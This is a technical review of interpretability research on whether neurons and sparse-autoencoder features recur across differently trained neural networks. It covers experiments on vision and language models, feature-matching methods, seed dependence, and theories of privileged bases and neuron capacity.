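Shu first tested whether information about an edit is spread widely over a layer. The edits blended a faint texture into the background of 1,024 bird photographs without changing the bird. For each of three layers in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, Shu divided the neurons into four separate blocks. Shu then estimated the network's response to the edit twice for each block, once from the neurons in the block and once from the neurons outside it. The two estimates agreed much better when they came from the same photograph than when they came from different photographs with the same texture edit. In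 the ResNet-18's third stage, the difference in cosine similarity was between 0.555 and 0.595. So separate groups of neurons contained overlapping information about the background.

Shu then selected two groups of 384 neurons in one layer of the vision transformer. Shu chose group A for its effect on the difference between the scores for American coot and brambling, and group B for its effect on the difference between the scores for black swan and ruffed grouse. On 264 other photographs, Shu weakened each group's response to the background edit by 10% and measured how the size of the edit's effect changed.

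| Group with a weaker response | Coot minus brambling | Black swan minus ruffed grouse |
|---|---|---|
| A | +19.25 | −10.90 |
| B | −7.64 | +40.50 |

The values are averages in hundred-thousandths of a logit, the unit of the scores before the network converts them to probabilities. A positive number means the background mattered more once the group responded less, so the group had been counteracting the background's effect. A negative number means the group had been adding to that effect. Group A counteracted the background in one comparison and added to its effect in the other, while group B did the reverse. Both comparisons used scores from the same run of the network, so a difference in what the neurons encoded can't explain the result.

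The effects are very small, however. The largest is about 0.0004 of a logit, which would change the probability in a two-class choice by at most 0.0001. The pattern holds on average, but only 97 of the 264 photographs individually showed it for group A, and 115 for group B. The experiment involved groups of several hundred neurons, so it doesn't show that any single neuron has opposite roles.

Shu found a similar reversal in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Adding the same vector to its activations shifted the choice between "red" and "blue" by an average of 0.0065 logits in the intended direction with one type of prompt, and by 0.0018 in the opposite direction with another. In Llama-3.2-1B, the shift was in the intended direction with both prompts. This test is less well controlled than the one with photographs, because the prompts also differed in wording, length and the position of the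 question, which affect other activations in the model.

A change in how a network uses a neuron requires a different correction to the neuron's description than a change in what the neuron encodes. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, training on colour made shape harder to decode, so a description of what the layer contains would have to change. In Shu's experiment, the same description of what activates the neurons fits both comparisons, and only a description of their effect on the output has to change. Retraining can cause both kinds of change. To tell them apart, a researcher could run the same inputs through the network before and after fine-tuning. If a neuron's activations are nearly the same but ablating it now has a different effect on the output, the network's use of the neuron has changed, but what the neuron encodes has not.

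## Comparing sparse features instead of neurons

If most neurons are mixtures of features, two networks can represent the same features and still have few matching neurons, like networks A and B in the earlier example. Scores for whole layers can detect this agreement, but they don't identify which features the networks share. Researchers have therefore tried to separate the mixtures with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and then match the resulting features one at a time.

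### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of a finished network, whose own weights stay fixed. It rewrites each activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions dᵢ from a learned dictionary. In the version that Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) use in *Towards Universality*, an encoder calculates the weights and a decoder adds up the directions:

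fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),  x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x).

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction x̂, and the second penalises active features. The dictionary contains many more features than the layer has neurons (here, 24,576 features for 768 neurons), but only a few are active at a time. A TopK SAE replaces the second term with a fixed limit, keeping the k largest values of fᵢ and setting the rest to zero.

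Suppose a layer has two neurons, and feature a adds (0.71, 0.71) to their activations while feature b adds (0.71, −0.71). When only a is present, describing the activations neuron by neuron takes two values of 0.71, which add up to 1.41. A dictionary with an entry for a's direction needs a single value of 1, so the penalty is lower. But if a and b often occur together, the activations are often (1.41, 0). Separate entries for a and b then need two values of 1, while an additional entry for the pair needs a single value of 1.41, so adding it lowers the penalty. The directions an SAE learns therefore depend on how often features occur together in its training text, as well as on the network.

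A researcher still has to work out what each feature means. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists two ways to do this: finding the inputs that activate a feature most, and changing the network's activations along the feature's decoder direction. The first method has the same weaknesses for features as for neurons.

SAE features have no fixed order, so comparing two SAEs also requires a matching rule. One rule is to match features whose activations correlate on the same inputs. Another is to match features with similar encoder or decoder directions, but this only works directly for SAEs trained on the same layer of the same network, because the axes of different networks don't correspond.

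### A transformer and a Mamba model

Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers and no attention. Mamba instead carries information forward in a state that it updates at every token. Both models were trained on The Pile with the same tokenizer, so this comparison isolates architecture better than most. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of every layer and ran 1 million tokens of web text through both models. For each Pythia feature, they recorded the highest correlation with any Mamba feature, and they did the same for neurons.

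| Comparison | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| Two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs for two Pythia models with different seeds | 0.76 |
| SAEs for Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |
| Neurons in Pythia and Mamba | Almost no similarity |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation appears even between SAEs trained on the same language model. Changing the model's seed lowers the average correlation by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by 0.02 more. For over 60% of Pythia features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the other Pythia model. Matches also tended to occur at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia usually had its match near layer 8 of Mamba. The recurrent model RWKV-169M gave similar results, with slightly lower correlations.

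The difference between SAE features and neurons is large, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Mamba has no exact counterpart to Pythia's neurons, so Wang and colleagues used the activations after one of its nonlinearities. The search for matching SAE features also had 589,824 candidates in Mamba, far more than Mamba has neurons, and having more candidates improves the best match by chance.

The average also depends on how many simple features the SAEs contain. Correlations close to 1 mostly came from features that respond to a single token, such as a digit or a punctuation mark, which are easy to match between two models that read the same tokens. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, often because two features shared a theme but responded most strongly to different examples of it. Features with correlations below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable.

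Wang and colleagues also looked at whether Mamba and transformers use the same algorithm to continue a repeated sequence, predicting B after "A B … A". They replaced activations along selected paths in Mamba and found that it combines information about A and B and retrieves it when A recurs, much as transformers do. But Mamba stores this information one token later, at the token after B. This is stronger evidence of similar function than correlation, though it covers only one simple behaviour and doesn't test the matched features.

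### Are matched features arranged in the same way?

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether matched features also have similar relations to one another. For example, if the features for two emotions point in similar directions in one model, the matching features in another model might also point in directions similar to each other. All the models were transformers from the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families, and the two models in each pair shared a tokenizer.

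Lan and colleagues first matched each feature in one SAE with the most correlated feature in the other, using 10,000 to 30,000 tokens. They removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no shared word among their five top-activating tokens, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. This usually left 10% to 30% of the pairs. They then compared the decoder directions of the remaining features with SVCCA, treating each matched pair as a data point.

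Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.70, while random pairings of the same features averaged 0.009. Representational similarity analysis of the same directions gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairings. Linear combinations of the decoder directions therefore correspond fairly well across the two models, but the distances between features correspond much less.

The random baseline shows that the matching does better than chance. But the filters removed 70% to 90% of pairs, so the result supports a similar arrangement only for a selected minority of features. The main experiments also don't compare neurons by the same rule, so they don't show whether SAE features recur more often than neurons.

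A control with an untrained network suggests that the matches don't come only from the text. Lan and colleagues trained SAEs on a Pythia-70m with random weights and compared them with SAEs for the trained model. Only about 1% of pairs passed the filters, and their similarity scores were very low. When SAEs for trained models were trained on the same amount of text, 2% to 4% of pairs passed. The main experiments, where 10% to 30% passed, would suggest a larger difference, so the low scores are stronger evidence than the small number of pairs.

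### One dictionary for several models

Matching features between separately trained SAEs can miss a feature that both models have if only one of the SAEs learned it. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead trains one dictionary for several models at once, using a shared set of features to reconstruct every model's activations, with a separate decoder for each model.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a shared dictionary of 32,768 features for four language models with roughly 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Because the models use different tokenizers, they aligned stretches of text that contained the same characters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but during training all four must use the same 128 features for each stretch of text. Half of the time, a single model chooses these features, so the SAE can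 later work with only one model running.

The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs. The same feature's activations in different models correlated 1.8 times as highly as the activations of features from separate SAEs that were matched afterwards. When 128 features were selected separately for each model, an average of 59 were common to all four. These common features alone explained 72.5% of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 80.3% for all 128.

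Training partly creates this agreement, because the loss rewards each model's features for reconstructing the other models' activations. In a smaller experiment, removing this reward lowered the correlation between models from 0.87 to 0.70. The remaining correlation may also be partly due to the requirement that all the models use the same features.

Ognev and colleagues also tested the dictionary on Qwen3.5-2B, which was not used to build it and which has a different form of attention in most of its blocks. They froze the existing encoders and decoders and trained a new pair for this model. The new pair retained 97% of the variance explained by the model's own SAE. This is better evidence that the dictionary suits other architectures, because the features had been fixed using only the original models. However, the new encoder still learned to match the features selected for those models.

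Descriptions of the features often transferred between models, but the features' effects on the output were less consistent. Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly each feature affects the text a model produces, and these scores had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. The same feature may therefore activate on similar text in two models but affect their output differently.

Joint training can also hide features that only one model has. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, studied crosscoders, which learn a common dictionary for two models. If dᴬ and dᴮ are a feature's decoder directions in models A and B, its relative weight in A is

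|dᴬ| / (|dᴬ| + |dᴮ|).

A value near 0.5 indicates a shared feature, and a value near 1 indicates a feature found only in A. Standard crosscoders favour shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models usually reduces the loss more. In artificial data with 2,048 known features, the crosscoders learned features exclusive to one model later than shared ones. The proportion of shared features in a crosscoder is therefore a biased estimate of how much two models have in common.

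To correct for this, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved a part of the dictionary for each model. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the Qwen part included a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and the Llama part included one for American exceptionalism. Changing the Qwen feature's activation changed how much the model censored its answers on sensitive topics. Such features probably come from the models' training data, but Llama and Qwen also differ in architecture. On the artificial data, reserving features recovered more of the exclusive features, but it also biased the results by mislabelling more shared features as exclusive.

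### Different features from the same activations

The comparisons between models assume that the features an SAE finds belong to the network. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training two TopK SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

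Because both SAEs described the same activations, Paulo and Belrose could compare directions. They used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger SAE with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

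The share of features without a counterpart fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. Among nine SAEs trained from different seeds, an average of about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another SAE responded to fragments of words. A single SAE can therefore miss features that look meaningful.

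These figures are compatible with the average correlation of 0.81 between Wang and colleagues' two sets of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose required a one-to-one match in both encoder and decoder directions, while Wang and colleagues allowed several features to share a partner and compared only activations. Wang and colleagues also used SAEs with a penalty on active features, which Paulo and Belrose found agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs.

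Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, give a theorem that helps explain why two SAEs may disagree. Let the expected loss be

R(θ) = E[ loss of an SAE with parameters θ on activation X ],

averaged over the activations that the training text produces. An SAE trained on a random part of the data will converge on the same features as one trained on all of it, as the amount of data grows, under four conditions. Both must have the same expected loss, their average loss on the data must approach it, training must find its minimum, and only one set of features, apart from their order, may achieve that minimum.

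Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to training settling in different local minima, which would mean that it doesn't reliably find the best solution. Several sets of features may instead do equally well, and Ghosh and colleagues report that Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this. The features that changed with the seed contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, and they fell within low-dimensional subspaces that recurred across seeds. On this account, the SAEs learn the same subspace but different axes within it, much as networks A and B do. That would make seed dependence less of a problem for claims about what a layer represents, but not for claims about a particular feature.

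### Making the features more consistent

Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds in SAEs that had fewer features, fewer features active at a time or longer training. Smaller SAEs presumably leave out some rarer features, so greater consistency may mean less coverage. Paulo and Belrose also describe a method by Marks and colleagues that trains two SAEs together and pushes their features to align. Because the two SAEs are trained to agree, a researcher would need to compare separately trained pairs to show that the features are reproducible.

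Training on more data also increases the overlap between SAEs. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with different numbers of tokens and compared them with an SAE trained on 500 million. The share of features that met a strict matching rule rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. The natural upper limit for this share is the overlap between two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens with different seeds, which may be well below 100%.

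Reconstruction quality is a poor indicator of such differences. With 5 million tokens, the SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, even though almost none of their features matched. Ognev and colleagues report that three seeds of their shared dictionary explained nearly the same amount of variance, but this doesn't establish that the dictionaries contain the same features. A researcher who makes a claim about a feature needs to check whether it reappears in other training runs.

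### The training text of the autoencoder

The example of features a and b shows why the text might matter even if training always found the best solution. An SAE can represent both features with a single entry if they always occur together in its training corpus, but it needs two entries if they occur separately. The network and its response to any given sentence are the same in both cases. The two corpora produce different expected losses, so Ghosh and colleagues' theorem gives no reason to expect the same features, however much data each SAE receives.

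The experiments so far suggest that the results depend partly on training data, but they don't isolate the effect of the choice of corpus. When Lan and colleagues trained their own SAEs on 100 million tokens of RedPajama, a large text collection, 2–4% of matched pairs passed the filters, compared with 20–30% for existing SAEs, such as those for Pythia, which were trained on about 8 billion tokens of The Pile. They attribute the difference to the smaller amount of data, but the source of the text also differed.

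Ghosh and colleagues kept the source the same and varied which activations the SAE received. They chose activations either at random or by favouring those far from the ones already chosen. Random selection gave better reconstructions, but in 79% of comparisons the more varied selection gave features that a language model could describe more accurately. The amount of data was the same, so the mix of activations must have affected what the SAEs learned. Changing the source from novels to computer code would probably alter that mix more, though this experiment doesn't show by how much.

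A direct test would train SAEs on equal amounts of text from two corpora, with several seeds for each, and match their features on a third corpus. If SAEs trained on different corpora shared fewer features than SAEs trained on the same corpus, the difference would be due to the text. Ognev and colleagues instead tested their trained dictionary on Wikipedia, which was not in its training data, and the models agreed about as well as before. This suggests that the shared features still work on a second kind of text, but it doesn't show whether an SAE trained on Wikipedia would learn them.

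Using SAE features instead of neurons therefore makes the results depend partly on the autoencoder's training data. A neuron is already part of the network when someone chooses a probing dataset, so the dataset affects only the neuron's description. An SAE feature is learned from a chosen text, so that choice helps determine the feature itself. The feature's description can also change with the probing dataset, as the description of BERT's neuron 221 did.

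## Theories of which neurons recur

Usually only a small share of neurons have a close match in another network, but in some layers there is no obvious reason to expect any matches. How many matches to expect depends partly on whether the layer has a nonlinearity.

### Rotating a layer

Suppose that a layer has no nonlinearity, so its activations are Wx, and that the next layer multiplies them by V. Then for any invertible matrix M,

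V(Wx) = (VM⁻¹)(MWx).

A network with the weights MW and VM⁻¹ computes the same function, although each of its neurons is a mixture of the original ones. Elhage and colleagues make this argument about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the start of a language model, and conclude that such a layer has no privileged basis. Penalising large weights still doesn't favour one version, because a rotation leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged. Two training runs could therefore learn the same function and have no neurons in common.

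A ReLU after the layer changes this. In the earlier two-feature example, network A has the neurons f₁ (curve) and f₂ (red), and network B has the mixtures (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2. The table shows both networks before and after the ReLU.

| Input | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red curve | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (√2, 0) | (√2, 0) |
| curve, not red | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, √2) | (0, √2) |
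| red, no curve | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −√2) | (0, 0) |
| neither | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−√2, 0) | (0, 0) |

Before the ReLU, a linear map converts each network's activations into the other's. After the ReLU, A still gives a different pair of numbers for each input, but B gives (0, 0) for the last two inputs, so no later layer in B can distinguish them.

With ReLU, the only invertible linear changes that the next layer can always undo are reordering the neurons and multiplying them by positive numbers. Multiplying by a negative number doesn't work because ReLU(−z) and −ReLU(z) are generally different. If z is 2, for example, the first is 0 and the second is −2.

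However, a nonlinearity makes the neurons special only if it acts nonlinearly on the values they take. For example, if we add a constant of 2 to both of B's neurons, their values are positive for all four inputs. The ReLU then leaves them unchanged, and the next layer can undo the mixing as before.

Even then, neurons need not recur. The ReLU prevents us from rotating a finished network, but another training run could produce different neurons that work equally well. Elhage and colleagues also warn that although a privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons, it doesn't guarantee that they will.

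### When similar layers must have similar neurons

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that under some conditions two networks must have matching neurons. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant converts one layer's values into the other's, and strongly aligned if the individual neurons match after reordering and rescaling. If two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, measured just before the nonlinearity, then every neuron in the earlier layer whose nonlinearity the task uses must have its own match in the other network.

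For ReLU networks, the proof relies on the bend at zero. Suppose one network has a neuron ReLU(t − 1), where t is some feature of the input, and another has ReLU(t − 2). Before the ReLU, adding a constant converts one into the other. After the ReLU, the first neuron's activation starts to rise at t = 1 and the second's at t = 2. No linear map plus a constant can move a bend, so if the next layers are weakly aligned too, the two networks must have bends in the same places. Each bend is where one neuron's input crosses zero, so the neurons must correspond.

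The theorem also gives a minimum for the share of matching neurons. If the task requires at least m neurons with a nonlinearity in use, and the layer has d neurons, then

share of matching neurons ≥ m/d.

Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by m, the number of neurons it requires, so harder tasks guarantee more matches. For example, a task that requires 300 of a layer's 400 neurons would force at least 75% of the layer's neurons to match. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that, for sufficiently minimal networks on sufficiently hard tasks, weak alignment at the final layer implies weak alignment at every earlier layer.

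This explains well how single neurons could recur without anyone designing them to, but it is harder to say how often its conditions hold. Nobody knows m for a task like predicting text, and large networks usually have more neurons than they need. Yamins and Nayebi have versions of the theorems for approximate alignment, but the alignment still has to be close. The low scores in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* and the low share of universal neurons in GPT-2 suggest that real networks often fall some way short of the conditions.

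### Testing real networks by rotation

Researchers can check whether a network's neurons are special by rotating its activations and repeating the match with another network's. If the neurons are arbitrary, the matches should be just as good after the rotation. Network Dissection applied the same idea when comparing neurons with human concepts, and Gurnee and colleagues used random mixtures as a baseline for a similar purpose.

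The test needs a score that changes under rotation, which rules out CKA and CCA. Averaging each neuron's best correlation does work, but it favours wide layers. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, give an example of two uncorrelated networks X and Y that both match a wider network Z perfectly. This can happen if Z simply contains a copy of every neuron in X and Y. Their alternative is

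s(X, Y) = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ρ(i, j),

where ρ(i, j) is the correlation between neuron i in X and neuron j in Y. The weights Pᵢⱼ divide each neuron's match among several partners, and every neuron in a network must receive the same total weight. If X and Y have three neurons each and Z has all six, only half of Z's weight can go to copies of X's neurons, so X and Z score 0.5 instead of 1. With this score, Khosla and Williams found that networks share the responses of individual neurons more than chance would predict, even in deep layers.

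*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to brain recordings and to convolutional networks with different architectures and training objectives. The axes were consistent across the networks, across individual brains, and between brains and networks trained on the same type of input, such as images.

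*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) separates two questions that these comparisons can blur, whether a network depends on its particular neurons and whether other copies learn the same ones. It found that a network can't simply compensate for an arbitrary rotation of its activations, so its particular neurons do matter. But copies trained from different random weights did not converge on the same neurons, even when the networks were very wide. The neurons became more alike when the copies shared identical, frozen early layers. These results are compatible with the above-chance matches, because neurons can resemble each other more than random mixtures do and still be far from identical.

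De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, quantified this middle position for 12 language models. They studied the residual stream, the vector that each block of a model reads and adds its output to. They ran 627 sentences through the models and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then used some of the sentences to match each neuron in one model with its most correlated neuron in another, and measured the correlation between the matched neurons on other sentences.

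The average correlation between Pythia-160M and the other models was 0.27 with the original neurons and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is tiny, but the original neurons scored higher in all 12 comparisons. De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best matches. That rotation did far better than the original neurons, so most of what the models share doesn't line up with single neurons. They report that in convolutional networks, the original neurons come much closer to the best rotation.

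These tests don't explain why training produces matching neurons. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested whether matching neurons help performance by training 180 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10. For a chosen layer, half the networks were also trained to match a reference network's neurons as closely as possible, and the other half as poorly as possible. Networks with closer matches were more accurate for every layer tested, and the gap was wider for deeper layers.

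This fits the idea that some sets of neurons work better with a nonlinearity. However, the score the networks had to raise or lower also depends on what the layer represents as a whole, so lowering it may have made the networks discard useful information as well as rearrange it. A fairer test would keep the distances between inputs the same and change only the directions of the neurons.

### Specialised neurons without a nonlinearity

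In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) found special neurons even in layers without a nonlinearity, so the nonlinearity can't be the whole explanation. They used image networks to predict one person's brain activity, recorded with fMRI while the person looked at photographs. They then refitted the prediction using only the neurons that had the largest weights. If a small share of the neurons predicts almost as well as the whole layer, the useful information is concentrated in those neurons.

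The baseline was a random rotation, which replaces the original neurons with random mixtures of them. In several vision transformers, whose layers have no nonlinearity at the output, a small group of original neurons predicted brain activity better than an equally large group of random mixtures. In some of these models, the original neurons did as well as the principal components. With the same architecture, this advantage over random mixtures was larger after self-supervised training or training on captioned images than after training on ImageNet's labels.

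The brain recordings came from a single person, and the networks trained on captions also learned from different images. As with BERT and XLNet, concentrated information doesn't imply that neurons recur. But de Varda and colleagues did compare neurons between models, and their results suggest the same conclusion. The residual stream also has no nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately.

Both papers suggest that the optimiser could be responsible. With ordinary gradient descent, rotating a layer doesn't affect learning. If G is the gradient of the weights and R is a rotation, the gradient in the rotated network is RG, so every update is a rotated copy of the original. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, breaks this symmetry because it scales each weight's update separately, according to the recent size of that weight's gradient.

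If two weights have gradients of 3 and 1, Adam's first step changes both by about the same amount, which we can write as (1, 1). If we instead describe the same weights by their sum and difference, each divided by √2, the gradients become 2.83 and 1.41, and Adam again takes a step of (1, 1). In the original coordinates, that step is (1.41, 0), so the second weight doesn't change, even though describing the weights differently leaves the network's function the same.

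Adam therefore treats the neurons' axes as special, but this alone doesn't explain why two networks would put the same feature on one of them. De Varda and colleagues suggest that each position in the residual stream may receive most of its input from a few neurons that do have a nonlinearity, and that the position inherits their behaviour if those neurons recur. They haven't tested this. They did find that the advantage of the original neurons was close to zero before training. Between Pythia models that differ only in their seed, the average advantage rose from 0.003 to 0.014 during training, mostly after the first fifth. So most of the advantage comes from learning, whether or not Adam is the cause.

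### A limited supply of clean neurons

Dravid and colleagues offer a theory of which features should get a neuron to themselves, which none of the above explains. They use it to explain why larger models have more recurring neurons, but these make up a smaller share of all their neurons. The theory assumes that a network has more features than neurons, so it separates some features more cleanly than others.

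The theory ranks features by importance, meaning how much a feature helps to reduce the loss. The feature with rank r has importance

w(r) = C r^(−β), with β > 1.

If β = 2, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first. A feature's isolation s is measured in the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly. It is the variance in that neuron that comes from the feature, divided by the variance that comes from everything else. An isolation of 3 means that the feature accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variance.

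Isolating a feature has diminishing returns. If one estimates a feature with a variance of 1 from its best neuron, the variance of the remaining uncertainty is 1/(1 + s). Raising s from 0 to 1 cuts this in half, while raising it from 10 to 11 only lowers it from 0.091 to 0.083. In terms of information, the gain is proportional to log(1 + s). The network therefore maximises

Σ w(r) log(1 + s(r)), subject to Σ s(r) ≤ κN,

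where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The budget is limited because each neuron has a limited average variance and always contains a little noise.

At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that receives any. Otherwise the network could gain by moving some from one feature to another. The value of a little more is w(r)/(1 + s(r)), and setting this equal to a constant gives

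s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for ranks up to r₀, and 0 beyond it.

Features past the cutoff r₀ get no isolation and remain mixed together. To find r₀, Dravid and colleagues treat the rank as continuous and set the total isolation equal to the budget:

κN = ∫ from 1 to r₀ of [ (r₀/r)^β − 1 ] dr.

For β = 2, the integral is (r₀ − 1)², so a budget of 10,000 gives r₀ = 101.

If two networks isolate a feature equally well, with isolation s, and fill the rest of the neuron with unrelated mixtures, the correlation between the two neurons is s/(1 + s). If a feature counts as recurring when its isolation is at least τ = 3, the neurons have a correlation of at least 0.75. The condition (101/r)² − 1 ≥ 3 gives r ≤ 50.5, so about 50 neurons recur. With a budget of 1,000,000, r₀ is 1,001 and about 500 neurons recur.

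| Rank of feature | Isolation with a budget of 10,000 | With a budget of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101 | 10,019 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 400 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 99 |
| 500 | 0 | 3.0 |

A network with a hundred times as many neurons has only ten times as many recurring ones. In general, the number of recurring neurons grows in proportion to N^(1/β). The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 would correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2. The table also shows why recurring neurons should become more selective in larger models, as Dravid and colleagues observed. The feature with rank 50 barely passes the threshold in the small network but dominates its neuron in the large one. Rarer features, such as those specific to code or mathematics, pass the threshold only in sufficiently large networks.

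The exact counts are less reliable than the growth rate. Summing the isolation over ranks instead of integrating gives about 39 and 390 recurring neurons for the two budgets, still a tenfold increase.

### How well the assumptions hold

Dravid and colleagues checked the theory with artificial data. They gave each feature its predicted isolation in two simulated networks, filled the rest of each neuron with separate random mixtures, and applied their usual matching rule. The number of matches grew at close to the predicted rate for values of β from 1.5 to 3, so the rule can recover the predicted growth even though it has no correlation threshold. Because the simulation assumed the predicted isolation, the test doesn't show that training allocates isolation this way. They leave the derivation from actual training to future work.

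β is currently inferred from the same growth in matches that it is supposed to explain. A better test would estimate β separately, for example from how much the loss rises when each feature is removed, and then use it to predict that growth.

The theory also assumes that isolating a feature in one neuron benefits the network. But the next layer takes input from many neurons at once, and it could recover both features perfectly from network B's activations before the ReLU. The theory still ranks B below A, because each feature accounts for only half the variance of each neuron in B and so has an isolation of at most 1. The theory therefore needs another reason why single neurons matter, such as the nonlinearity or the optimiser.

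Another assumption is that each feature contributes to the total separately. This isn't always true. For example, Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured one of two equally predictive features. In such cases, a feature's value depends on what else the network has already learned.

The most important assumption for comparing networks is that both rank the features in the same order of importance. If they don't, the lower of a feature's two ranks determines whether its neuron recurs, because both networks must isolate the feature well enough. Suppose a JavaScript feature ranks 40th in a network trained mostly on code and 400th in one trained mostly on novels. With a budget of 10,000, only the first network isolates the feature well enough, so there is no match, but with a budget of 1,000,000, both do. On this theory, larger networks should recover some of the matches lost to differences in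 training data.

Moderate differences in how networks rank features might not change how fast the number of recurring neurons grows. If no feature's rank differs by more than a factor of ten between the networks, at least a tenth of the expected neurons still recur at every size, so the count grows with the same exponent. This could be why models from different families, trained on different data, still follow a power law.

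A complete change of ranking has a much larger effect. Suppose each network has four times as many features as neurons, κ = 1, and the two rankings are unrelated. The smaller networks each isolate 50 of 40,000 features, so they would share about 0.06 features on average (50 × 50/40,000). The larger ones each isolate 500 of 4,000,000, which again gives about 0.06. The number of recurring neurons would stay near zero however large the networks became. Real tasks and datasets lie between these cases, since photographs of scenes and objects both contain edges and textures. Training a series of networks of increasing size on two very different datasets could show whether the number of matches grows more slowly than between networks trained on the same data.

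### Several equally good solutions

A shared task doesn't guarantee a shared ranking either, because several features may be equally useful. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied such a case in *A Toy Model of Universality*. They trained small networks to combine two elements of a mathematical group, a set with an operation that follows certain rules. For example, the numbers 0 to 6 form a group under addition on a seven-hour clock, where 3 + 5 = 1.

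On their interpretation, the networks use representations, which turn each element a into a matrix ρ(a) so that multiplying matrices mirrors the group's operation: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). To score a possible answer c, the network calculates

trace( ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹ ),

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when c is the correct answer. For the seven-hour clock, ρ(a) can be a rotation by k × a sevenths of a full turn, and the score becomes

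2 cos( 2πk(a + b − c)/7 ).

For a = 3 and b = 5, this is highest at c = 1 whether k is 1, 2 or 3. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks with different seeds consistently used solutions from this family but differed in which representations they learned and in what order.

Such networks can use the same method yet have no matching neurons. Suppose one network represents a with cos(2πa/7) and sin(2πa/7), and another with cos(4πa/7) and sin(4πa/7). Over the seven possible values of a, every correlation between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other is zero, so no linear map predicts either layer from the other, and linear CKA is zero. Both networks always give the right answer, but their final scores aren't linearly related either, so Yamins and Nayebi's theorem about alignment spreading back from the final layer doesn't apply.

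The clock's symmetry makes the choice of k arbitrary. Doubling every number on the clock turns the solution with k = 1 into the solution with k = 2 and leaves the rules of addition unchanged. The random starting weights therefore determine which values of k a network uses. A clock with 113 hours has 56 different values of k, so if two networks each used five at random, they would share fewer than one on average (5 × 5/56, or 0.45).

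Photographs and text probably contain few exact ties like this, but may contain many near ties. In the capacity model with β = 2, the most important feature is four times as important as the second, while the 500th is only 0.4% more important than the 501st. Small differences in the starting weights or the order of the data could easily swap features that close in importance, but would be much less likely to change which features come first.
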